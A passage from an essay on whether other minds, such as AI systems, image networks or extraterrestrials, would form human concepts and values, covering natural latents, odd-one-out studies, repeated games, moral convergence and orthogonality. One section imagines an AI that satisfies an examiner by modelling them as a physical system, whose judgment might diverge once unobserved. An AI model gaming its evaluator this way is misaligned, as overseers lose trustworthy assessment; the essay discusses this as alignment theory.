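| The coin's bias | Yes, to within a few percentage points | Yes |
| Which side the coin favours | Yes, unless it is nearly fair | No, because the first half still shows how strong the bias is |
| A full record of the first 500 flips | No, only from the first half | Yes, because there is nothing left to learn about the first half |
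| Whether the total number of heads is even | No | No |

The portion has to be large because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes an earlier version of the theory, which required only that 999 rolls of a loaded die be about as informative as 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell get much tighter guarantees by splitting the rolls in half and requiring each half to be enough on its own.

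Their main theorem is that if you can work out one quantity from either part of a system, and the parts are independent once you know a second quantity, then you can work out the first from the second. This is because the parts share the first quantity, and the second must contain everything they share.

Two learners may explain the same flips differently. Suppose Alice thinks about the coin's bias, while Bob has never heard of probability and thinks about the exact shape of the coin's bend. If the bend explains everything the two halves of the flips have in common, the bias can be calculated from the bend, though Bob's concept may also contain details that Alice's lacks. If both concepts are natural latents, each can be calculated from the other.

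Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might explain the flips by memorising the first half, or the second, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from either half alone, which is the second condition.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem allows for error, and a small failure of the conditions weakens its conclusion only slightly. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first. A person who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side that was, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias will have an uncertainty of at most about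 0.12 bits.

### The temperature of a gas

Temperature plays the same role for a box of gas as bias does for the coin. Once the gas has settled, a thermometer gives the same reading in every corner, so measuring any small region is enough to find the temperature of the whole box. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about how molecules move in one corner by observing those in another.

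*The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 account of his research, explains why different observers would summarize a gas in the same way. Every collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of how they are moving. Even if each collision only doubled the error, it would grow by a factor of 10^30 in far less than a millionth of a second, because a molecule in air collides several billion times a second. Even a superintelligence would start with some error, so its best forecast would soon depend only on the gas's total energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

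What counts as a short time depends on the observer. A creature the size of a molecule might care about the next collision and have no use for temperature. The argument is still convincing for creatures that live at a scale broadly similar to ours.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems assume that both learners agree on what the parts of a system are and make the same predictions about them. They also assume that each learner has some quantity that explains everything the parts have in common. So the theorems don't apply to two creatures if one detects a gas by its heat and the other by its smell. A contributor to the discussion of *Natural Latents The Math* argues that space and time largely settle what the parts are, since any physical creature's senses are at a particular place and time. This seems reasonable for regions of a gas, but less so for the parts of a conversation.

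Nobody has proved that the world contains many natural latents, or that real learners will use the ones that exist. Wentworth and Lorell note that some systems have none, and it is an open question which environments have many. They expect real learners to use natural latents where they exist, for two sensible reasons. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that explains what the parts of a system have in common, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It also doesn't depend on any single observation, which suits a learner whose senses sometimes fail.

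The guarantee about Alice and Bob is only that her concept can be calculated from his, and he might never do the calculation. As Wentworth pointed out on AXRP, a system could scramble everything on the way in, unscramble it on the way out, and still perform perfectly.

The two conditions are still a useful test for everyday concepts. "Oak" largely meets both. You can identify the tree from a leaf, an acorn or a strip of bark, and once you know it is an oak, you learn little more about its acorns from the shape of its leaves, although a drought can stunt both. The concept of an individual person also largely meets the conditions, because a face, a voice or a drop of blood is usually enough to identify someone.

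"Measles" is less clear, because the rash identifies it but the fever doesn't. "Illness" in general is even less clear, because measles, scurvy and depression have no single cause or symptom in common. In each, something has stopped working as it should, and a learner needs some idea of how a body or mind should work to recognize that. "Cup" has a similar problem. A fragment might identify a particular model of mug, but what mugs, goblets and paper cups have in common is mainly that people drink from them.

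### Which one is the odd one out?

Psychologists map everyday categories by showing people three objects and asking which is least like the other two. Whether people group two of the objects together can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk. People might group them together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but if it is wine, they might group the milk with the wine instead.

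The largest collection of these odd-one-out judgments, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. To test a network on it, researchers find which two objects in a triplet have the most similar representations and count the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and no network could match every choice because people disagree with each other. The researchers who collected the data gave 1,000 of the triplets to 25 people each, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that the highest possible score was about 67 percent. A network that scored 50 percent would be about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

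*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a study in which Du and colleagues had two AI models make the same kind of judgment. ChatGPT-3.5 handled only text, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also took pictures. The researchers looked for a small set of scores to explain the choices, such as how animal-like an object is or how fine its pattern is. They ended up with 66 scores per object for the people and for each model. The models' arrangements of the objects strongly resembled the human one, and also resembled activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

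Both models are old and learned from human writing, so the likeness comes at least partly from that writing. The differences between such models and people are more informative, because they show which parts of a concept human text doesn't convey. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested representations from language models on choices that people had made by looking at pictures. The models' predictions fell short of the best possible score, and the models diverged from people on features that depend on how things look.

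In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues examined the same gap by comparing language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two large surveys of people. Some ratings were about fairly abstract features, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is. Others were about how much people experience it through each of the senses, or through movements of the hand, foot or mouth. The models agreed with people most on the abstract features, less on the senses and least on movement. Models that had also learned from pictures agreed with people more closely on features related to sight.

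A model that has only read about cups may know a great deal about what people do with them and still miss part of what a cup is to someone with hands. An extraterrestrial with a different body would miss that part too, and it wouldn't have our books to learn from.

### What 162 image networks have in common

Networks that learn from pictures can show whether object categories also arise without text. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested 162 image networks on 12 pictures of each of the 1,854 objects. Some networks had learned from pictures with captions or labels, and others from pictures alone. For each network, the researchers broke down the similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions, with a score for every picture on each dimension. They then measured how closely each dimension matched its counterpart in every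 other network.

People looked at the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. Among the dimensions most widely shared between networks, 80 percent grouped pictures at least partly by a kind of object or an idea, such as animals or food, and 4 percent made no sense to people. Among the least shared, 78 percent made no sense. This fits Wentworth's hypothesis well, because the dimensions that many networks learn tend to be ones that people recognise.

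Untrained networks scored close to zero, so everyday categories differ from the rough sense of number, which appears even in networks with random weights. Design, size, training task and training data didn't explain why some networks had more of the shared dimensions. But networks with more of them were better at predicting human judgments of similarity and the activity of cells in a part of the macaque brain that recognises objects. Macaques don't learn from captions, but their eyes and hands are much like ours, which might explain some of the similarity.

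However, the shared dimensions are only part of what these networks learn. Even the most widely shared one scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with a typical 0.84 when the analysis was repeated on a single network. The dimensions peculiar to one network contributed as much as the shared ones to which pictures it treated as similar. Some of those may be useful categories that people don't have, which a human rater would say made no sense. And because the networks all learned from human photographs, some of the likeness may come from the photographs.

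### Pictures that only one network recognises

Two minds can also be compared by what they fail to tell apart. On a screen, a mixture of red and green light looks the same to most people as pure yellow light, although the two are physically different. Scientists call such pairs metamers. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks:

1. They gave a network an ordinary picture, say of a bear, and recorded the activity in one of its layers.
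2. They started again from random noise and adjusted it, little by little, until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer.
3. They checked that the network still put the new picture in the same category as the original.
4. They asked people to choose which of 16 categories the new picture belonged to.

People could usually recognise metamers that matched an early layer of the network, but most of those that matched a late layer looked like noise or meaningless texture, and people did little better than guessing. The same thing happened with networks that recognised spoken words. Training the networks to resist deliberately misleading pictures made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than ordinary pictures.

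These networks had a category that matched "bear" on ordinary photographs but also included endless pictures that no person would call a bear. As with "grue", their category and ours agree on familiar cases but differ on others. An odd-one-out test would not reveal this, because it uses only pictures of real objects.

But other networks usually couldn't recognise one network's metamers either. The strange part of each category seems to be unique to that network, while many networks and people share the part that covers real bears. This is roughly what Wentworth would predict, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a single network in unfamiliar conditions.

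### The dog's idea of a chair

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in the early twentieth century that every species lives in its own *Umwelt*, a world made up only of what its senses detect and what its body can act on. His best-known example is the tick, whose world includes almost nothing in the forest except the signs of a mammal it can feed on. It waits on a twig until it smells an acid that mammals give off, then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a patch without hair and starts to feed.

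Uexküll also described what an oak is to the creatures that use it. A forester sees timber, a fox has a roof among the roots, an owl has a perch, and a beetle has bark to lay its eggs under. None of them needs a concept that covers the whole tree.

Wentworth replies to this kind of objection that concepts differ when experience differs, and that minds given the same experience would form much the same concepts. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if you took them somewhere snowy. This is a good answer when the difference is in the senses, because a species can learn about things it can't sense, as humans did with radio waves.

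It works less well where creatures differ in what they do. In another of Uexküll's examples, a dog learned to jump onto a chair when it heard "chair". When the trainer took the chair away and repeated the word, the dog jumped onto other things it could sit on, including some that no person would call a chair. The dog could see the shape of a chair, but it grouped things by what its own body could do with them. We do the same when we count both a beanbag and a throne as seats.

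Both ways of grouping may be natural in Wentworth's sense. The number of useful summaries of the world could far exceed what any one creature needs, and a creature's body and aims would determine which ones it learns. Two species might then have only natural abstractions and still share few of them. This is Kukla's selection problem applied to everyday objects instead of physics.

### A mind that could do without cups

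Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects unfamiliar concepts for a different reason. He wrote that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth guessed in a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, that this is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right.

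In the discussion that followed, Wentworth defended Yudkowsky's side with the extreme case of an AI that predicts everything by calculating the behaviour of quantum fields. To answer an exam question about a cup of tea cooling on a table, this AI doesn't need the concept of a cup, or even of a question. It can treat the examiner as one more physical system and work out which marks on the paper will lead that system to award a perfect score.

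Another participant explained why this could matter even if the AI always passed. While the examiner is there, the AI's predictions have to match a real person's reactions. If the examiner leaves and the AI has to act on what the examiner *would* accept, it must use its own stand-in for the examiner's judgment. A stand-in built from quantum fields might have matched the examiner in every past case and still differ greatly in the next one.

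Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work like this, and his argument about the gas helps explain why. No observer knows exactly how every particle is moving, and collisions quickly ruin any forecast that depends on such knowledge. A machine predicting what would happen at a tea party would have to use summaries, as we do. This seems a strong reply to the extreme case, but it doesn't show that the machine would use *our* summaries.

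One critic of the hypothesis, in the same discussion, expects that an AI will understand our concepts perfectly well but need different ones to make much better predictions than we can. Something like this has already happened in medicine. Doctors used to diagnose "dropsy" in patients whose bodies swelled with fluid. They now diagnose heart failure, kidney disease or liver disease, which are much better predictors of what will happen to the patient and which treatment will help. Doctors now have little reason to identify the patients who would once have been diagnosed with dropsy, but they still can, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would lead us to expect if dropsy was a natural latent.

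Yudkowsky's reply to the post was milder than the line Wentworth had quoted. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more disagreement over concepts about what one can do with things, and the most over concepts that depend on how the mind that has them works, in which he includes human values. His example of this last kind was "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort might not have that concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them. When someone asked for concepts that don't depend on the mind in this way, one answer was "apple", "gluon" and "marriage".

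Wentworth answered a year and a half later, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do. It might still form a concept of what *humans* find easy, because that would help it predict them.

A machine or an extraterrestrial that never drank would have no need of its own for the concept of a cup, and one that never fell ill might not group measles and scurvy together as illnesses. But if it wanted to predict what a thirsty person would reach for, or explain why someone had stayed home from work, it would have good reason to learn both concepts from us.

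## Would it arrive at human values on its own?

A mind that learned about thirst and illness to predict people's behavior would share those concepts with us, but it might not care whether anyone was thirsty or ill. A species that had never met us would have to develop both the concepts and the concern on its own.

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, distinguishes human values from their inputs. The inputs are the things people care about, such as persons, pain and forests, while the values are people's caring about those things and ranking some above others. He thinks the inputs are probably natural abstractions. At first he gave about a 70 percent chance that both this and the general hypothesis were true, and he later raised his estimate to at least 85 percent. He is agnostic about whether the values are natural abstractions too, and has said that his 2020 post *Alignment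 By Default* explained the difference poorly.

His view is partly an answer to the puzzle of how people can care about something in the world that they can only pick out with an idea in their heads. Someone who wants a forest to survive cares about the forest itself, and wouldn't be satisfied with a convincing film of it after loggers had cut it down. But "forest" is a summary in people's minds, and physics has no such category. If forests are natural abstractions, the world itself supports the summary, and another mind could pick out the same thing.

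Some things people care about fit this account badly. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want where it is, so another species would need to know what we want before it could tell our weeds from our flowers. Even where the account fits, it doesn't imply that another species would care. Extraterrestrials might understand very well what a forest is but value forests only as fuel. People who share all the inputs also disagree about how to rank them, for example when deciding whether to clear a forest for a hospital. Wentworth's main reason for doubting that human values are natural is that they differ so much between distant cultures.

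### Why repeated dealings reward cooperation

Minsky's economics principle implies that extraterrestrials would have goals of some kind, but he left open whether they would want to cooperate. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a reason to expect at least some cooperation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes an early version of the problem from David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so they work alone and both lose their crops. Suppose the farmers face this choice every year, with the payoffs that Heller (2026) and the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* both use.

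| | Second farmer helps | Second farmer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer helps** | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| **First farmer refuses** | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

In any single year, a farmer does better by refusing, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses. Two self-interested farmers will therefore both refuse and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

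Now suppose that each farmer helps until the other refuses, and after that never helps again. Let δ be the weight a farmer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is below 1 if the farmer is impatient, or if there may not be a next year. A farmer who always helps gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A farmer who refuses gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, which comes to

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

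Helping is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. So two farmers who value next year at least half as much as this year have no reason to stop helping. If δ is the chance that there will be another year, a value of 1/2 means they will deal with each other only twice on average.

The calculation makes no mention of human beings, which is why it is the best argument for convergence. It applies to any creatures that meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and gain from one another's help. It doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate, though. As *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, it is also stable for both players to refuse forever, since neither gains by being the only one to help. And if the farmers know which year will be their last, they will refuse in that year, so they have nothing to lose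 by refusing the year before, and so on back to the start. (Real people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds anyway.)

Cooperation can also be stable on unfair terms. Suppose the second farmer helps every year and the first only every other year, and that any departure from this pattern ends all help for good. The first farmer's payoffs average 4 a year. The second farmer's alternate between 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5, which is still better than the 1 a year each would get if neither helped. If δ is 0.9, neither can gain by breaking the pattern. Two species could therefore both learn to cooperate and still have quite different ideas of a fair share.

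The bigger gap concerns those who can't retaliate. An ox, for example, will pull the plough even if the farmer does nothing for it beyond keeping it alive. The farmer gets 5 every year by giving nothing back and 3 by being generous, so giving nothing back is better for him however much he values the future. Hume accepted this consequence. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment, and thought humanity would require us to treat them gently but we wouldn't owe them justice.

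Many people care about animals, strangers' babies and generations not yet born. Some motive other than fear of retaliation must explain this, and a species could reliably return favours without having that motive. We should hope that any civilisation far ahead of ours has it, because we would be as powerless to retaliate as animals are now.

### Messages about altruism

Vakoch, one of the critics of Lincos, has worked for years on how to tell extraterrestrials about altruism. In *An algorithmic approach to communicating reciprocal altruism in interstellar messages*, Vakoch and Matessa (2011) base their lesson on the repeated game. They begin with stars losing mass as they age, which extraterrestrial astronomers should know about. They then describe creatures whose loss of mass represents losing health and finally life. The creatures play a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which shows the drawbacks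 of always cooperating and of always refusing. The lesson ends with Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

This seems a better way to explain human conduct than Freudenthal's classroom, since the whole game can be written in numbers. Its weakest step is probably inferring health from mass, because a receiver whose species sheds half its body to reproduce might think the dying creature had successfully reproduced. A receiver who followed every step would learn what reciprocity is, which it may well know already, but not whether we practise it.

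In an interview (Jones 2002, *Doug Vakoch's And Lands Beyond Beyond*), Vakoch said that it would be a lie to tell extraterrestrials we are always altruistic, and that they might grow suspicious if we kept mentioning our altruism. He also suggested saving some of our information so that we would have something to trade later.

Frank Drake, who designed the Arecibo picture, was more hopeful about the receivers. In his foreword to Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism*, he noted that altruism is common among Earth's more complex animals and argued that it probably evolves elsewhere, partly because planets are round. He reasoned that a round planet has a limited surface and so limited resources, which lead to competition, then to evolution and eventually to altruism. But competition for limited resources is also a good explanation of theft and war. The physicist and novelist David Brin, in *The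 Dangers of First Contact*, complains that people who search for alien signals have assumed that advanced civilisations are altruistic because of their own Western liberal values. The messages have come from a similarly narrow group. Vakoch (2005) reports in *Representing Culture in Interstellar Messages* that a workshop in Paris on how to encode altruism drew people from ten countries, but most were from Europe and North America.

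Even if Drake is right about how extraterrestrials treat each other, the repeated game gives them little reason to be generous to us. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020) calls it a huge gamble for a civilisation to run a powerful beacon for centuries without knowing whether anyone is there. One exchange of favours with the star cluster Drake aimed his picture at would also take about 50,000 years, and few creatures can value a payoff that distant half as much as one today.

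### What sixty societies praise

If the needs of cooperation shape morality, people everywhere should approve of much the same things. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, using accounts of 60 societies around the world by anthropologists and others. They derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory and evolutionary biology, then searched 3,460 paragraphs from these accounts for signs that a society considered each kind good or bad.

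Of 962 such signs, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

| Behaviour | Societies, out of 60, with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
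| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 |

The near-unanimity is a little less impressive than it looks, because coders were instructed to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. But the low figure for dividing resources, the study's measure of fairness, probably understates how common that norm is. The researchers counted only dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute, which left out a great deal of praise for sharing in general. The original accounts weren't written to answer this question, so a society may have had a norm that they don't mention.

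People can agree on a list of norms and still disagree a lot about what to do. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family above group and others group above family, though they couldn't measure this. Smith and Kurzban, two psychologists who commented on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared reward. Both players favoured fairness, but the one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the reward in proportion to the work, while the other preferred equal halves.

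The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality also covers matters other than cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead, and that hitting someone without cause is about as basic as wrongs get. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is wrong only when it is uncooperative. It can be right as punishment and, in their theory, is morally neutral in some purely competitive situations, including some conflicts between groups. If they are right, the part of morality that game theory explains best contains no general objection to hurting outsiders. It may even require hurting them, since "helping one's group" in their list includes going to war for it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008) describes an argument by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles that self-sacrifice within groups and hostility towards other groups evolved together, because groups with both traits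 won territory from groups without both.

The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about extraterrestrials, which is that all 60 of its societies are human. The researchers chose them to reduce the chance that one had taken its norms from another, but their members all share the same long childhoods, fears and ancestors, who lived in groups for millions of years. As evidence of independent convergence, the 60 societies are closer to one case than to 60. Other animals are better evidence, and Curry and colleagues note that many species defer to whoever holds a territory first and that some primates react badly to unequal treatment. But a bird that backs away from an occupied branch doesn't need an idea of property, let alone of right and wrong. Bloom makes the same point about rats and dogs, which cooperate but presumably have no idea of duty.

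### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined how morality might differ if people were raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried women would, like worker bees, consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Natural selection can favour helping a relative because relatives carry copies of the same genes, and the closer the relationship, the greater the sacrifice it favours. On average, a human shares half of those genes with a brother or sister. The fractions are different in bees because males hatch from unfertilised eggs. If the queen has mated only once, a worker shares three quarters with a sister and one quarter with a brother. The same principle that leads to fairly even affection in a human family favours sisters over brothers by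 three to one in such a hive. So even if every intelligent species valued helping family, the way a species reproduces would affect whom its members think they should help, and how much.

Darwin expected some convergence. He thought that the bees in his example, or any other social animals with enough intelligence, would develop a conscience as we do and feel that they ought to have followed one impulse rather than another, though their duties would differ from ours.

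The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the best reply a year later. He felt sure that a superior bee would hope for a milder solution to overpopulation. He meant that intelligent creatures don't just obey their instincts, and that bees who could reason about killing their brothers might see something wrong with it. Darwin answered in his second edition that humans were not an encouraging precedent, since many societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. But Sidgwick could reply that most people today, having thought about it, consider those killings a terrible wrong.

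### If there are moral facts

Sidgwick's reply is most convincing if there are moral facts for the bees to discover. Moral realists believe that there are, and that these facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. If one of them is that suffering is bad, capable reasoners on different planets might all discover it, as they might all discover that there are infinitely many primes.

The comparison with primes both helps and hurts the moral realist. Like platonism about numbers, moral realism implies only that extraterrestrials could find the facts, not that they would. Mathematicians have proofs, which even people who dislike the conclusion can check. Nobody has anything similar for ethics, and philosophers who have thought about it all their lives still disagree about whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five. A realist therefore needs to explain how minds get from wherever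 they start to the moral facts.

Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution makes this very hard to provide. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. The realist then has to explain how that influence relates to the moral facts, and there are two options:

- There is no relation. In that case evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they ended up near it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
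- Evolution favoured ancestors who could detect the moral facts. This is a scientific claim, and Street thinks it loses to a simpler one. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children had more surviving children, whether or not it was true that they ought to.

Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the valuer's attitudes. If we had evolved differently, different things would have been valuable for us. On this view, Darwin's bees make no mistake when they kill their brothers, unless killing them violates the bees' own standards.

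The obvious reply is that people can correct their evolved attitudes by reasoning. Street answers that we can judge one value only by relying on others, which evolution also influenced. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) made a stronger reply, using an idea from Sidgwick. They pointed out that we would not expect natural selection to favour the principle that everyone's good matters equally, strangers' as much as our own children's. So they concluded that Street's argument undermines our partiality to family and group, but not that principle.

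If they are right, humans and the bees might converge by discarding the preferences that served their own genes, which might leave both with impartial concern for everyone. But showing that evolution didn't directly produce a belief doesn't show where the belief came from. Humans might arrive at impartial concern only because they happen to have both sympathy and a habit of asking for consistent reasons. A species with the same habit but no sympathy might end up equally indifferent to everyone.

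Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply such arguments to AI. They think that anyone trying to give AI systems the right values has to consider which human values are discredited by their evolutionary origins, and they note that humanity's moral record is not reassuring. If moral facts exist, a mind that did not arrive at human values might be closer to the moral truth than we are.

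### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be far better at these than any human and use them only to calculate digits of pi or make paperclips. Better planning would help it make more paperclips without giving it a reason to want something else.

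Bostrom's thesis can hold even if, as a realist may object, a mind that really understood a moral fact would be moved by it. He can reply that a mind without that kind of understanding could still be extremely good at getting what it wanted, and that it would be no less dangerous if philosophers declined to call it fully rational.

The better reply is that Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely to exist. A species that cared only about the digits of pi would neglect food and die out. Bostrom agrees, and expects extraterrestrials' motives to be much more like ours than machines' motives would be. Because an alien would have evolved, he wrote, it wouldn't be surprising if it had motives to do with food, injury, disease and protecting its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent those who took without giving, and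 care about its reputation. His list overlaps a good deal with Curry's.

An artificial mind might never have had young to protect or a reputation among its peers, since engineers could have designed its goals or an automatic procedure could have shaped them. It might still cooperate with anyone strong enough to be a useful partner, because cooperation helps with most goals. The repeated game would then explain how it treated its equals, but not what it ultimately wanted.

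### How much would a small difference matter?

Even a species that shared most of our values might differ in a few. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a few differences could be enough to produce a future with almost nothing we would value. For example, a mind might have almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the experience it rated best and replay it forever. A mind that lacked only our value for conscious experience might fill the universe with busy, clever activity and leave nobody there to enjoy it. Yudkowsky later compared this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like the person you wanted.

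Yudkowsky argued that other minds would not need boredom to make them explore, because a mind can explore for purely practical reasons. He said this kind of curiosity ends once the mind has found the best option. But people want variety even when they already know what they like best.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied in 2022 that people's values probably differ even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range of values rather than a single set. Most of us wouldn't call a future shaped by another person's values worthless. If a nonhuman mind's values fell within that range, we would have no more reason to fear them than to fear other people's.

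Yudkowsky's examples also assume a mind that pushes what it values to the limit and has enough power to remake everything. Among creatures that had to compromise with each other, a missing value would do less damage, because others would supply some of what each one neglected. But if a whole species never got bored, compromise wouldn't produce variety for its own sake, because none of its members would want it. Grace's reply works best for differences of emphasis, such as those between societies that put family first and those that put the group first. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a value that is missing altogether, which a different ancestry could plausibly cause.

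### Is kindness an accident?

Nate Soares, who runs the research organisation Yudkowsky founded, argues that kindness might be one of the missing values. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) he accepts that human ancestors gained from cooperating, but thinks evolution could have secured those gains in many ways. It happened to use feelings, in creatures with limited brains who lived in small groups of others very like themselves. We can predict what another person will do by imagining being them, which works well when the two brains are much alike, and this habit may lead us to share their pain. A mind that could calculate when cooperation would benefit it would get the same gains without caring about anyone, and would stop cooperating when the calculation changed.

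One answer is that the conditions Soares lists may not be so unusual. A species that builds radio telescopes has probably taught its young and lived in groups whose members had similar brains, and it will have evolved before it could do game theory. Feelings that make cooperation automatic might be the first solution to evolve in any such species, much as counting is probably the first arithmetic that a searching mind finds.

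Another answer is that calculation may be a worse strategy than it appears. The philosopher David Gauthier called people "translucent" because others can often tell what we intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that creatures whose intentions are visible may do better if they can bind themselves to a course of action than if they reconsider at every step. Someone who will plainly cheat as soon as it benefits them finds few partners. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as guilt and sympathy bind us in this way, since they are hard to fake and hard to switch off. If so, evolution could favor creatures that really care about their partners. The argument is weaker for machines, which may be able to hide their intentions completely or, if others can read their programs, prove them without feelings.

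Neither answer gives a reason to be kind to those who would make useless partners. Humans sometimes sympathize with them anyway, perhaps because our sympathy is too crude to depend on whether a suffering creature can ever help us in return. Big eyes and cries of pain trigger it, in seals as well as babies. Another species might sympathize only with those who could help it in return, or might respond to signs that humans don't give.

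Wentworth suspects that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though he isn't highly confident. He also agrees with Soares that their human forms may be specific to a world where most of the minds one meets are human. Extraterrestrials who evolved among their own kind might treat each other with a kindness we would recognise, but feel no kindness towards us.

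## What do language models learn about human values from human text?

People have written for thousands of years about what they admire, resent and want, and a language model learns by predicting what they wrote. This gives it a large head start over an extraterrestrial species, which would have to develop anything like our values by itself.

Suppose a story begins, "Ana lent her brother the rent money. He spent it on a holiday, and when she found out she was". A model that predicts "furious" as the next word will do better than one that predicts "delighted". To predict such cases reliably, a model has to keep track of who owes what to whom, who knows about it, and how people feel about being let down. Similar knowledge helps it predict the text of advice columns, court judgments and obituaries. But the training rewards only accurate prediction, so it gives the model no reason to want Ana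 to get her money back.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how much moral knowledge comes from text prediction alone. They used base models, which have had no further training as chatbots. For each model, they searched for the set of verdicts that were most consistent with one another according to the model, without giving it any human verdicts to learn from. On two collections of moral questions, these verdicts matched human judgments better than chatbots' answers did.

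Models inherit this likeness to people from their training text, but they don't get it by quoting that text. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched one model's public training text for phrases from the model's moral explanations. Only about 3 percent of the wording in its English explanations was copied. A model can inherit a way of judging and apply it to cases nobody has written about, as people do with what their parents taught them.

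Models trained on different text learn different values. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. Given the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a stock figure of antisemitic journalism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is a single sample from a leading prompt, and another of the models, given a neutral prompt, wrote a harmless birth notice. Still, the example illustrates how the values in text change over time, while arithmetic stays the same.

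### Six moral directions

A model might predict moral reactions from a single signal that something in the text is right or wrong, or it might represent different kinds of wrong separately. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked inside three open models to see which they do. The study used the categories of moral foundations theory from psychology, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity and degradation).

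For each category, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 sentence pairs, each with one sentence containing moral content of that kind and one neutral sentence of similar length, grammar and topic. A probe was then trained to use the model's activity to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The probe's weights form a vector in the direction that best separates the two groups. Reblitz-Richardson compared the six directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

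In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six moral signals was about 0.26, or an angle of 75 degrees, so the signals were distinct but partly related. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and whether a sentence was positive or negative. Their average cosine was 0.013, or an angle of 89 degrees.

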